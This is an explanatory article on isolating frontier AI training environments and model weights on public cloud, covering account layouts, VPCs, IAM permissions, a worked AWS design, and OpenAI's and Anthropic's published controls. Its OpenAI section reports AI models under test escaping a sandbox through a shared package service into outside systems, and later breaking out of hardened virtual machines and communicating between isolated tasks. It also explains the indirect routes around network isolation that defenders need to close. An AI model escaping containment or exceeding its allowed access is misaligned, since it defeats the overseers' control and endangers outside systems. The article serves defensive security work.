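# Separating frontier AI training environments on public cloud: accounts, projects and virtual networks

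## How a rented training environment is divided

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and networking in its own data centres to many customers at once. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many AI developers train their models on thousands of these rented machines at a time, and often keep their research tools, products and office systems with the same provider. A company with its own building can put the training cluster in a locked room with no cable to anything else, but a company that rents has to divide its environment through settings in the provider's software. These settings work only if the provider keeps its customers apart from one another.

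### Weights, checkpoints and thieves

The files that most need protecting hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's structure (its architecture) and can pay for some computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research institute that interviewed 32 experts on protecting weights, estimated that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage and expected that figure to grow.

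Training lasts weeks or months, and in a cluster of thousands of processors some hardware is always failing. The training program therefore saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, at intervals so that the run can resume from the last one after a failure. A checkpoint holds the current weights and usually other numbers that the training method needs, which make it larger than the weights alone. Each machine works on only part of the model, and a replacement machine must be able to load the part its predecessor was handling, so checkpoints go to storage that the whole cluster can reach. This may be a shared file system built for such work or an object store, which keeps files in named buckets. Google Cloud's product list matches its own shared file system, Parallelstore, with Amazon's FSx for Lustre and Azure Managed Lustre. Researchers who test or adapt the model read from the same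 storage as the cluster. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and RAND's list of 38 ways to obtain weights includes exploiting extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with an existing model. A thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the developer applies. By 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly; RAND pointed to cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, with the best-funded state operations at the top. The experts disagreed most about what the strongest attackers can do,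 but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Insiders are the reason to divide an environment internally, since guarding its outer boundary does little against someone who already works inside it. Complete separation is rarely possible, because a commercial model has to be online to serve its users, so its weights must at some point move from training to the product.

### The parts and their names

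Everything a customer rents sits in an account, the cloud's basic container for resources and permissions. A large customer has many accounts and groups them in an organization, a hierarchy in which central administrators can set limits for all of them. On AWS, administrators create and govern the other accounts from the one at the top, called the management account. Azure places the equivalent powers in the customer's identity directory, the Entra tenant, instead of in an account. Google's version of the account is the project. According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, a project belongs to the organization and remains after the employee who created it leaves.

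A principal is any identity that can make a request to the cloud, whether a person, a program or a role. A role is a set of permissions that a trusted principal, sometimes from another account, can take on temporarily. On AWS, every role has a trust policy that lists who may take it on. Programs usually use roles because a role's credentials expire automatically.

The networking terms mostly carry over from physical networks, and AWS's *What is Amazon VPC?* compares a virtual network to one in a company's own data centre. A virtual network, or VPC, is a private network defined in software. A subnet is a range of addresses within it. A route table determines where traffic from a subnet goes, and firewall rules determine which connections a machine may make or accept. A private endpoint is a private address inside the virtual network through which machines reach a cloud service without using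 the internet. Two virtual networks have no route between them until the customer joins them, either by peering, a direct link, or through a transit gateway, a central router for many networks. Several such links can together create a route that nobody planned.

| General term | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Organization | Organization | Organization | Management groups under an Entra tenant |
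| Role | IAM role | Service account (nearest match) | Managed identity (nearest match) |
| Virtual network | VPC | VPC network | Virtual network |
| Subnet | Subnet | Subnet | Subnet |
| Route table | Route table | Routes | User-defined routes |
| Firewall rule | Security group rule | VPC firewall rule | Network security group rule |
| Private endpoint | VPC endpoint | Private Service Connect endpoint | Private Endpoint |
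| Storage bucket | S3 bucket | Cloud Storage bucket | Blob Storage container |

The matches in the table are approximate. On Google Cloud and Azure, "role" ordinarily means a list of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity, so the table gives only the nearest equivalents for a role that a program takes on. Subnets also differ. Microsoft notes that an AWS subnet lies within a single availability zone (one or more data centres within a region), while an Azure subnet spans all the zones of its region.

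### Two ways to reach a bucket

Route tables and firewall rules determine whether packets can reach a machine in a virtual network. A storage bucket, by contrast, belongs to a service that the provider runs for all its customers, and that service accepts requests at web addresses open to the whole internet. According to AWS's *Zero Trust architectures*, the security of these interfaces does not depend on network reachability. The caller signs each request cryptographically, and AWS checks the signature and the caller's permissions every time. The same rule applies to Amazon's own services. For example, the service that automatically adds and removes a customer's machines takes on a role in that customer's account and signs its requests.

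Both a machine inside the customer's virtual network and any outside computer with valid credentials can therefore reach the bucket. The customer's firewall filters only the packets that enter or leave the customer's own machines. A request from a laptop in another country to the storage service doesn't cross the customer's network, so the customer's flow logs, which record traffic at the network interfaces of its VPC, don't record it.

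According to AWS, a machine without internet access can still read from and write to an S3 bucket through an endpoint, so removing internet access does not by itself isolate the machine.

Cloud engineers also distinguish the control plane from the data plane, terms borrowed from network routers. The control plane is the interface for creating, changing and deleting resources, while the data plane does the service's everyday work. In AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, creating a storage bucket belongs to the control plane and fetching an object from it to the data plane. Launching a machine is a control-plane action that requires the provider to find a physical host, allocate a network interface, generate credentials and add firewall rules.

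Customers create and edit routes, subnets and firewall rules through the control plane. A principal with permission to change a firewall rule can therefore allow traffic that the rule would otherwise block. Even a carefully designed virtual network is only as secure as the permissions over the account that contains it.

### Identity, network and the provider's isolation

Any design for dividing a rented training environment depends on three boundaries: identity controls, which limit who can request what; network controls, which limit where requests can come from; and the provider's isolation between customers. The first two offer little protection without the third.

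The identity boundary consists of policies, which customers attach to principals and to resources such as buckets. Within one account, a grant on either the principal or the resource can be enough. For requests between accounts, both the caller's account and the account that owns the resource must allow the request, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*. In AWS's example, a developer tries to save a file in another account's log bucket, and the request fails because a rule in his own account forbids writing to anything with "log" in its name. This requirement is the main reason to use separate accounts, since a careless grant in the research account cannot by itself give access to a bucket in the account that holds the weights. Central administrators can also use organization policies to cap what either account may permit.

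The network boundary consists of routes, firewall rules and endpoints, together with conditions in the policies about where a request comes from. AWS's *Perimeter overview* combines identity and network in one formula:

Access in the perimeter ⇒ (trusted identity) ∧ (trusted resource) ∧ (expected network)

All three conditions must hold before access is possible, but meeting them does not grant access. An ordinary permission must still allow the particular action. "Trusted" is a broad category that includes every principal in the organization, so a perimeter of this kind keeps outsiders from the weights but does not separate the developer's own research staff from them. AWS therefore calls these controls coarse-grained and tells customers to keep their finer permissions.

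The formula leaves out isolation between customers because AWS is responsible for it. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon VPC* describes a VPC as lying in the customer's own "logically isolated area" of the cloud. "Logically" means that software separates unrelated customers, who may share the same equipment. AWS's *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements*, a 2020 whitepaper that AWS now keeps only for historical reference, defends this arrangement. It argues that people wrongly assume physically separate systems give better protection, when the most common attacks exploit remote flaws, human error and insiders. That is a fair point about common attacks, but AWS sells the shared product, and people who would go to great lengths to get frontier weights are not typical attackers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about side-channel attacks, which infer secret data from the side effects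 of a computation and matter more on shared equipment.

Customers who want less sharing can rent whole servers. Microsoft lists Google's sole-tenant nodes and its own Dedicated Host as equivalents. Renting a whole server keeps unrelated customers off the same physical machine, but all customers still share the control plane and the storage service.

### One program reads one checkpoint

Suppose a developer on AWS keeps its checkpoints in a bucket in one account and tests partly trained models in another, the research account. A test program on a machine in the research account needs one of those checkpoints.

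1. The program obtains temporary credentials for the role that the developer assigned to its machine. It uses them to sign a request to read one named object.
2. The request leaves the machine as packets. The machine's firewall rules must allow traffic to S3, and so must a separate access list on its subnet.
3. The subnet's route table must contain a route to S3. In this design the route leads to a gateway endpoint, a kind that AWS offers for S3 and that works through an entry in the route table instead of a private address. Without an endpoint or some path to the internet, the attempt ends here.
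4. The endpoint applies a policy of its own, which can restrict traffic to certain buckets or certain roles. As AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* notes, the default policy allows everything.
5. S3 now turns to identity. In the order set out in AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request for an object operation*, it begins with the caller's account, whose policies must allow this role to read this object.
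6. S3 then evaluates the policies of the account that owns the bucket. These must allow the role as well, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.
7. If another account owns the object itself, which can happen when one account writes files into another's bucket, S3 needs that owner's permission too. The bucket's owner can avoid the complication with a setting that makes it the owner of everything in the bucket.

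If every check passes, the checkpoint arrives in the machine's memory. No step tests the isolation between customers, which operates throughout in the server, the network and the storage system. The developer has no setting to control this isolation and no log entry to show that it worked.

If someone uses the same credentials on a computer outside the company, the request reaches S3 over the internet and bypasses the firewall, route and endpoint checks. The permission checks for both accounts have the same result as before. The developer can close this gap by adding a statement to the bucket policy that makes S3 deny reads unless the request comes from a named VPC or endpoint. AWS warns that the statement also blocks the same actions in its web console, so administrators lose a convenient way to open files. Exceptions to such rules tend to start with complaints about this kind of inconvenience.

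A program inside the research network could use credentials from an outsider's account to send data to that outsider's bucket. The developer's role and bucket policies don't apply, since neither the caller nor the bucket belongs to the developer. If the endpoint is the network's only way out, the endpoint policy is the one remaining check. AWS describes an easy mistake in writing this policy, which is to require only that the caller and the bucket belong to the same organization. That rule would allow the request because both belong to the outsider's organization, so the policy has to name the developer's organization.

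### What the provider secures and what the customer must configure

Cloud providers use contracts and documentation to divide security work between themselves and their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs virtual machines. The customer's share depends on the service. On a rented virtual machine, the customer must update the operating system, maintain the applications and set the firewall rules. With the storage service S3, Amazon also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages its data, chooses how to encrypt it and decides who may read it.

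The storage service therefore leaves the customer with less to do, but the customer still makes nearly every decision about who can read a checkpoint. *IAM is the Perimeter* (2023), an engineer's blog post on packetmischief.ca named after AWS's identity and access management system, lists the customer's duties for anything reached through a public interface: managing how users sign in, which calls the policies allow, access keys, and multi-factor authentication. If a bucket policy admits the wrong role, S3 is working as designed when it serves the weights to that role, and under this division the fault is the customer's. RAND includes incorrect configuration in its list of routes to the weights, alongside far more exotic methods.

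Some default settings favour convenience. A gateway endpoint allows all traffic to S3 until the customer writes a narrower policy. AWS also puts a default virtual network in every region of an account, configured so that the customer can launch machines and connect to them immediately.

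## OpenAI's research environment: the 2024 design and the 2026 revision

OpenAI blocked outbound traffic from its research clusters by default and allowed only a short list of destinations. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlines that environment, which OpenAI built on Azure, and the controls around unreleased model weights. In July 2026, AI models under test in an OpenAI research environment without direct internet access got out through a shared internal service and entered systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI made network changes that summer and announced in October that it would train its frontier models offline.

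### The design of June 2024

OpenAI's top priority was protecting unreleased weights, but its researchers needed to work with them. It also stores a lot of other data. Microsoft quotes the manager of OpenAI's supercomputing storage team on running Azure Blob Storage "at exabyte scale". An exabyte is a million terabytes, and RAND estimated the size of a frontier model in terabytes, so even a long series of checkpoints is probably a small part of the total. The controls had to single out the weights without slowing down work on the other data.

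OpenAI managed staff identities with Entra ID, which can require extra verification when a new session looks risky and can detect unusual logins. On top of it, OpenAI built a service called AccessManager, which used a policy for each resource to determine who could approve access. Requests for the storage that held model weights needed several approvers, and access expired after a set period unless renewed. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest a suitable role when a user searched for a resource, to reduce the use of broad, generic roles. Human reviewers were meant to catch bad suggestions.

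The research jobs ran on Kubernetes, software that starts containers (programs packaged with everything they need) and distributes them across a cluster. Kubernetes access rules limited the requests that users and programs could make to the cluster. Admission policies set a baseline for each job's network access and privileges on the machine. Containers normally share the host's operating-system kernel, so for some riskier tasks OpenAI added gVisor, which puts a further layer between the container and the kernel.

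Network policies denied every outbound connection that was not on the allowlist. The weights sat in Azure storage accounts with private links into the research environment, and programs using these links still had to pass Azure's identity checks. (A storage account is a unit within an Azure subscription, much smaller than an account in the general sense.) OpenAI defined the infrastructure's configuration in code. More than one person had to approve a change before it took effect, and an automated system enforced the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day.

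These controls suit the threat from insiders and stolen employee logins. A dishonest researcher would need several colleagues to approve a request for weights, and would need approval again when the permission expired. But when a job that is already running installs a software package, it uses a connection that OpenAI approved long before, and no approver reviews the individual request. OpenAI also allowed exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate, and called such exceptions vital in some cases.

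### Private links and the list of exceptions

If research machines reached Azure's storage service at its public addresses, the allowlist would need an entry for them, and a broad entry would also allow traffic to other customers' storage. A private link connects to one storage account through a private endpoint, so the entry is unnecessary. OpenAI gave this as its reason for using private links extensively. With the link in place, a customer can also close the account's public address to requests from outside the network.

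The shorter list of internet exceptions is easier to review, but it no longer covers every way out. Data can also leave through a private link, which a reviewer who reads only the internet exceptions will not find.

The risk a private link adds depends on what it connects to. A job linked to a storage account can read and perhaps write files there, and so can every other job or person with access to the same storage. A job linked to a service that fetches web pages has a path to the internet, even though the job's own network rules list only private addresses. By 2026, OpenAI's research environment included links to such a service.

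### One package service and one credential

OpenAI ran training and evaluation jobs in what it called a container-as-a-service environment, where each run had an isolated container with tools such as a command line and Python. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others needed a limited browser or a way to install packages. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes two internal services for those needs. WebCache gave access to internet content under central controls. OpenAI also hosted JFrog's Artifactory as a package mirror, which kept copies of public software so that the containers did not have to contact public registries themselves.

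A mirror is a sensible precaution, and it also makes installation more reliable. But it has to get its copies from somewhere. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on the incident, described the software as a proxy and cache for package registries, which gives a chain of two connections:

container → package service → public registries

OpenAI had approved both connections. The container's network rules governed only the first, and they did prevent the container from accessing the internet directly. However, anyone who can make the package service send requests of their choosing can use its outbound connection. The container can then indirectly reach whatever the service can reach.

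Two containers with no network path between them could both connect to this service, so a file that one managed to store there might be available to the other. To prevent this, the service would have had to keep their files and permissions separate. It had little basis for doing so because many of the jobs used the same credential, which OpenAI says was by design.

Permission systems identify callers by their credentials, so a hundred jobs that share one credential count as a single principal. An administrator cannot let one job write while restricting another to reading. The credential must carry every permission that any of the jobs needs, and revoking it cuts off all of them. The service's log also shows the same name for every request. This undermines one of the environment's aims, since OpenAI had listed poor attribution of a model's network actions among the risks that its controls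 were meant to reduce.

Separate, short-lived credentials for each run would have narrowed this bridge between jobs but not removed it, because the service checks the credentials, and someone who takes control of the service can bypass its checks. An operator who wants the jobs fully separate has to give each group its own copy of the service or do without it.

### The changes of July and August 2026

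OpenAI first blocked the containers' access to Artifactory and later removed the product from the environment. Jobs that used to install software on demand presumably now need their packages installed before they start, which is slower for researchers who change their tools often.

On July 20 OpenAI deleted the private links between the research containers and WebCache, and at first it denied the containers all outbound access. The links had let containers reach the internet without an internet exception. The longer-term plan in OpenAI's report prohibits high-risk jobs from reaching the internet either directly or "transitively", meaning through another system. These jobs may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research jobs can still get permission for live fetching case by case, a much narrower exception than before. A live request goes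 to the website and can carry data in the address it asks for, while a stored copy can be served without contacting the site.

A load balancer accepts connections at one address and passes them to the machines behind it. If it faces the internet, it exposes those machines to connections from outside. A rule against outbound connections doesn't block these inbound ones, and a principal with the right permission can create the load balancer through the control plane in minutes. OpenAI therefore added controls that prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers. As a result, teams with a good reason to publish a service from the research environment lose a quick way to do it.

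**Two layers of network isolation.** OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, behind two separate sets of network controls. One set is at the sandbox, the confined environment where the code runs, and the other is in the wider cluster infrastructure. The 2024 design relied on Kubernetes network policies, which software on each host commonly enforces. Code that escapes its container and takes over the host may be able to turn off that enforcement, but a second layer elsewhere would still hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the compromise of one job or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. Meeting that aim depends on how independent the layers are, because two firewalls that accept the same administrator's login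 can fail together. Every legitimate connection must also now be configured correctly in both layers.

**Control over the boundary.** OpenAI also set out to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network limits or creating new paths out. Anything with permission to edit a firewall rule through the control plane can get past the firewall. The 2024 design partly addressed this with reviewed configuration code, but review covers only the changes made through that code. If the automated system restores the expected settings several times a day, a rule that someone changed directly could stay in place for hours. Removing the job's permission to change network settings prevents it from doing this, but administrators must then make changes that a research tool might once have made itself.

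OpenAI moved the checkpoints of one family of internal research models to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. The 2024 design had linked the weights into the same environment that ran the experiments, so an attacker who compromised that environment had only one more permission check to pass to reach them. Copies in several research locations increase the risk, because each location has its own list of people and programs with access. OpenAI also gave up the use of the models, deactivating the prototype at the centre of the incident and withdrawing it from research access. The quarantine covered only that family and did not by itself change where OpenAI kept the weights of its other models.

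### The cost in paused research

The August post gives a total cost for the effort but doesn't break it down by measure. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

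The most visible disruption was to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Models often have to run code to attempt these tasks, so this training depends heavily on the containers OpenAI was rebuilding. On August 18, a significant number of jobs for Astra, the company's next model, were still waiting to move to the new environment, with safety and alignment work due to move first. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some research jobs were "slowly resuming", others needed further upgrades, and the largest run remained on hold.

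OpenAI slowed down partly because of the network, but also because early evidence suggested that Astra might have crossed the company's threshold for critical cyber capability. It used the two-week pause to extend its monitoring as well as to harden and test the environment. Still, because OpenAI had to add the separation to a running research programme, it stopped work that could have continued if the new environment had already existed.

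### Offline training from October

Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reported on July 30 that security experts thought the models with the strongest cyber skills might need a fully cordoned-off test environment, since ordinary restrictions on internet access had failed. OpenAI had already proposed six security measures in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), a month before it published its Azure design. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists network and tenant isolation among them.

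On October 23, 2026, OpenAI went further than its August plan by removing researchers' option to get live web access for a job as an exception. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents an "offline world" for training and evaluation, surrounded by several layers of isolation. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, described the change as ending internet access for frontier models during training.

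A rented cloud machine can't be air-gapped in the strict sense of having no network connection at all, because the provider needs some connection to start it, stop it and attach its storage. The customer can take it offline only by removing every route to the internet, including indirect ones, and then has to make sure that nobody adds one. The rules on load balancers and on jobs that alter their own boundaries therefore matter as much in an offline environment as they did before.

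After an earlier incident, OpenAI tested the new boundaries with its own strongest models. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences, but the failure of even hardened virtual machines is a reason to doubt that any one version of the environment is finished.

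By November 18 OpenAI was treating containment as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns sandboxes to the research stage and relies on other measures once a model is in use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the lesson that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Going offline makes the automatic stop simpler to operate, because any internet connection is then reason enough to stop the job. With an allowlist, the monitoring system has to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones.

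## A separate account for model weights: a worked design

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of one model family to restricted storage. A developer can instead start with a weights account, which holds model weights and as little else as possible. The design below uses AWS. Most of it also applies to Google Cloud and Azure, but one important part, the encryption key, works differently there.

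### Six accounts

AWS, Google and Microsoft each publish a reference layout for large customers. All three keep logs, networking and shared tools in their own accounts, separate from the customer's applications. These layouts are meant for ordinary companies, so this design adds the weights account.

Suppose the developer begins with everything in one account. Any administrator of that account can read the weights, and so can anyone who steals an administrator's login. The developer first moves the checkpoint bucket to an account with no machines and no virtual network, so an intruder there has nowhere to run code. Evaluation then gets its own account, because it involves many people and a lot of hastily written test code. The package mirror, the container images and the build tools go to a shared services account. Finally, the encryption key and the logs each move to an account with very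 few administrators.

| Account | What it holds | Direct access to the weights bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accelerators, a fast file system, the training program | Adds new checkpoints |
| Weights | One bucket of checkpoints | Controls the bucket's settings |
| Evaluation | Machines that load and test checkpoints | Reads checkpoints released for testing |
| Shared services | Package mirror, container images, build tools | None |
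| Keys | The encryption key for the bucket | None, but controls who can decrypt |
| Logs | Records from the other accounts | None |

The management account sits above all six and runs no jobs.

For shared services, "None" is accurate only as a description of their permissions. The build tools produce the program that runs in the training account, so anyone who can alter that program can use its role. OpenAI's package service similarly connected environments, though it had no permissions over the systems at either end.

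### Why the training run stays in one network

The developer could in principle also split the training run so that no single account held the whole model, but the hardware makes this impractical. The accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training, exchange results at every step, and a step may last only seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and the corrections the accelerators share at each step can be about as large.

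Providers sell special network hardware for this traffic. On AWS, it carries up to 3,200 gigabits per second for each P5 machine, but the traffic can't cross from one virtual network or availability zone to another. Ordinary network traffic can cross, but a run whose two halves were connected by ordinary links and a firewall would spend most of its time waiting. Developers also reserve accelerators well in advance, in blocks that the provider places close together. Dividing a block between two environments leaves expensive chips idle whenever one side has less work than the other.

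Developers therefore usually separate storage and evaluation from training. Evaluating a model of this size still takes several machines with fast links, but these can form their own small cluster that never exchanges traffic with the training cluster.

The design leaves a large gap because the live weights remain in the training account, in the accelerators' memory and on the fast file system, where an intruder who controls the training machines can read them. The weights account protects the archive of earlier checkpoints and finished models. It also means that evaluators do not need access to the training account.

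### Writing a checkpoint

The training program saves its checkpoints to the fast file system in its own account, so recovery from a failed machine involves no other account. A separate program, the uploader, copies some of these checkpoints to the weights bucket. Its role needs three permissions:

- `s3:PutObject` on the folder for this run, to add files.
- `kms:GenerateDataKey` on the encryption key, so that S3 can obtain a key to encrypt each file. (KMS is AWS's key management service.)
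- `kms:Decrypt` on the same key. This looks out of place in a role that only writes, but S3 accepts very large files in parts and must decrypt the parts before it can complete the upload.

The developer has to grant each of these permissions in both accounts, through the role's own policy in one and the bucket's or key's policy in the other. The machine also needs a route to S3 through an endpoint whose policy allows access to this bucket. It doesn't need a route to KMS, because S3 contacts KMS itself.

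The uploader role does not get `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read files, so it can't download earlier checkpoints even though it can use the key. A condition in the key's policy can also restrict the key to requests that come through S3. The role can't delete anything, and with versioning turned on, S3 keeps the old copy when someone uploads a file under the same name. An intruder with this role could therefore add a false checkpoint but not destroy a good one.

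If the file system fails and loses its recent checkpoints, the run has to resume from the bucket. A separate restore role, limited to one run's folder and available only with a second person's approval, is safer than letting the training role read the bucket at all times. With permanent read access, anyone who controlled a training machine could read the archive as well as the current model. Requiring approval will occasionally delay a restore while someone wakes an approver.

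### Reading it in evaluation

Someone with a release role in the weights account must tag a checkpoint before evaluators can read it. The release role needs `s3:PutObjectTagging`, which the uploader must not have. The bucket's policy lets the evaluation role read only files that carry the tag.

The evaluation role needs `s3:GetObject` on the bucket and `kms:Decrypt` on the key, again granted in both accounts. It also needs `s3:ListBucket` if the test program has to discover file names rather than read them from a list supplied with each release. Test results go to a bucket in the evaluation account. The role has no permission to write to any other storage or to change the weights bucket's settings.

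The evaluation program could instead take on a role inside the weights account. This shortens the policies, but the weights account must then trust another account's identities to act as its own, and that kind of trust has its own failure modes.

Many researchers need only the model's answers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists on its policy page plans from October 2024 that include research tools "without direct access to model weights". In this design, one program in the evaluation account would load the checkpoint and answer researchers' requests over the internal network. Only that program's role would need to read the bucket. Researchers who study or modify the weights themselves would need direct access, and the developer could create a role for them that expires.

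### The key in another account

S3 encrypts every file it stores and, by default, decrypts it for any caller with permission to read it. This encryption protects the files if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but not if the bucket policy gives the wrong people access.

When files are encrypted with a customer-managed KMS key, a caller needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. If an administrator trying to repair a failing job changes the bucket's policy to let everyone read, an anonymous request still fails because KMS needs an identified caller. A request from an unrelated AWS customer fails because the key's policy doesn't name that customer. If the changed policy also allows listing, outsiders may see the file names, but they can't read the contents. AWS also blocks fully public access to new buckets by default, but that block doesn't help when the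 policy names one wrong account. That account still can't read the files without permission to use the key.

If the key were in the weights account, the same administrator could grant access to both the bucket and the key, by mistake or deliberately. With the key in a separate account, an intruder must control both accounts to give a new reader access to the weights. For this to work, the key's policy should name individual roles. Many administrators name a whole account because it is simpler, but that account's own administrators can then decide who inside it can decrypt the weights.

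The key gives no protection against a thief with the evaluation role, which already has both permissions. It is also a single point of failure. Disabling it stops uploads and reads, and deleting it makes every checkpoint in the bucket permanently unreadable, so AWS imposes a waiting period of at least seven days before deletion. During an intrusion, disabling the key is a quick way to cut off further reads, but it can't recover what machines have already loaded.

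Google Cloud and Azure also let customers keep storage keys in a separate project or subscription. But on both, the storage service holds the permission to use the key and decrypts files for any caller allowed to read them, so a bucket opened by mistake would serve readable weights. The separate key still divides power between administrators and lets the developer cut off access in an emergency by disabling it. To check each reader's permission to use the key, the developer has to encrypt the checkpoint in its own software before uploading it and distribute the keys to that software safely.

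### Separate account, organization or provider

In the design so far, the weights account belongs to the same organization as the other five accounts. The developer could instead put it and its key account in a second organization, or put it at a different cloud provider.

| What an attacker controls | Separate account | Separate organization | Separate provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation role | Can read released checkpoints | Same | Same |
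| Shared services account | No direct access to the archive | Same | Same |
| Organization's management account | Can reach everything | Unreleased archive survives | Unreleased archive survives |
| Training provider's own systems | Everything is at risk | Everything is at risk | Unreleased archive survives, live run does not |

When a customer creates an account through its AWS organization, AWS by default adds a role that gives the management account full administrative rights over the new account. The weights and key accounts both have this role unless someone removes it. An intruder with one stolen top-level login to the management account can therefore take control of both accounts and undo their separation.

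A second organization fixes this for the archive, but only if it also has separate administrators and a separate sign-in system. If both organizations accept logins from the same company directory, one attack on that directory can compromise both. Released checkpoints remain exposed, because the first organization's management account controls the evaluation account and can use its role. The developer also has to run a second management account, a second set of central policies and a second emergency login procedure. Rules that allow access from "our organization" must now name both, and the two lists of exceptions must be kept consistent.

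A second provider has a different permissions language and log format, so staff have to learn both providers' systems well enough to notice mistakes in either. Every checkpoint also has to be copied between the clouds, which requires an outbound path from the training environment that the developer would otherwise close. The provider that runs the training still holds the live weights. The contested forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are therefore no more secure than the companies supplying the computing power.

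A developer that sells its model through several clouds may have no separate provider for the archive, since selling this way can require copies of the weights with more than one provider. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as its own service. An archive somewhere else would add one more place to defend. For most developers, a second organization at the existing provider looks like the better choice, because stolen administrator logins are far more common than the failure of a whole cloud.

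### Anthropic's published controls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and obtains a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission times out automatically. In its announcement, Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls and described many of them as established good practice. One control that it considered more specific to model weights limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. That control was "preliminary" at the time.

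In the worked design, two-party approval would protect the restore and release roles. It can't protect the uploader, which has to run unattended around the clock. Anyone who changes the uploader's code can use its role without an approver, so code review is part of the same control. Anthropic required cryptographic signatures on all changes in its sensitive code repositories, and extra reviews for some of them.

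Anthropic's stated aim was to resist criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. The company excluded state attackers that target it specifically, and any insider who has access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The insider exclusion covers everyone who uses the approval system. Two-party approval probably protects better against a thief with one employee's login than against a dishonest researcher whose colleagues are used to approving their requests.

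Anthropic gave further details in its risk report of February 2026, which lists ten notable controls. Privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour. Operations on sensitive resources fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Another control prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists ten controls of the same kinds but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to a blog post on its security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

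Between those two reports, Anthropic carried out a company-wide security effort that began in April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. To do this work, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features.

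The company's current policy commits it to less than these reports describe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, commits the company to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but says the specifics may change. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2. Earlier versions specified required controls for each level, which Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid". Anthropic reports using two-party approval and bandwidth limits, but under the current policy it could replace them with controls it judged at least as strong.

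The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels once models can stand in for rare weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". Physical security for the prototypes had received less attention. Anthropic has also set a target date of July 1, 2027 for a broader hardening of its internal systems.

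### How long two terabytes take

Bandwidth limits work because weights are large. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and a link of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

At 100 megabits per second, the same transfer takes ten times as long. Anthropic has not published its limits, so the rates in the table are illustrative. The last column assumes that the thief first stores each weight in a quarter as many bits, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

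| Total outbound rate | 2 terabytes | Compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

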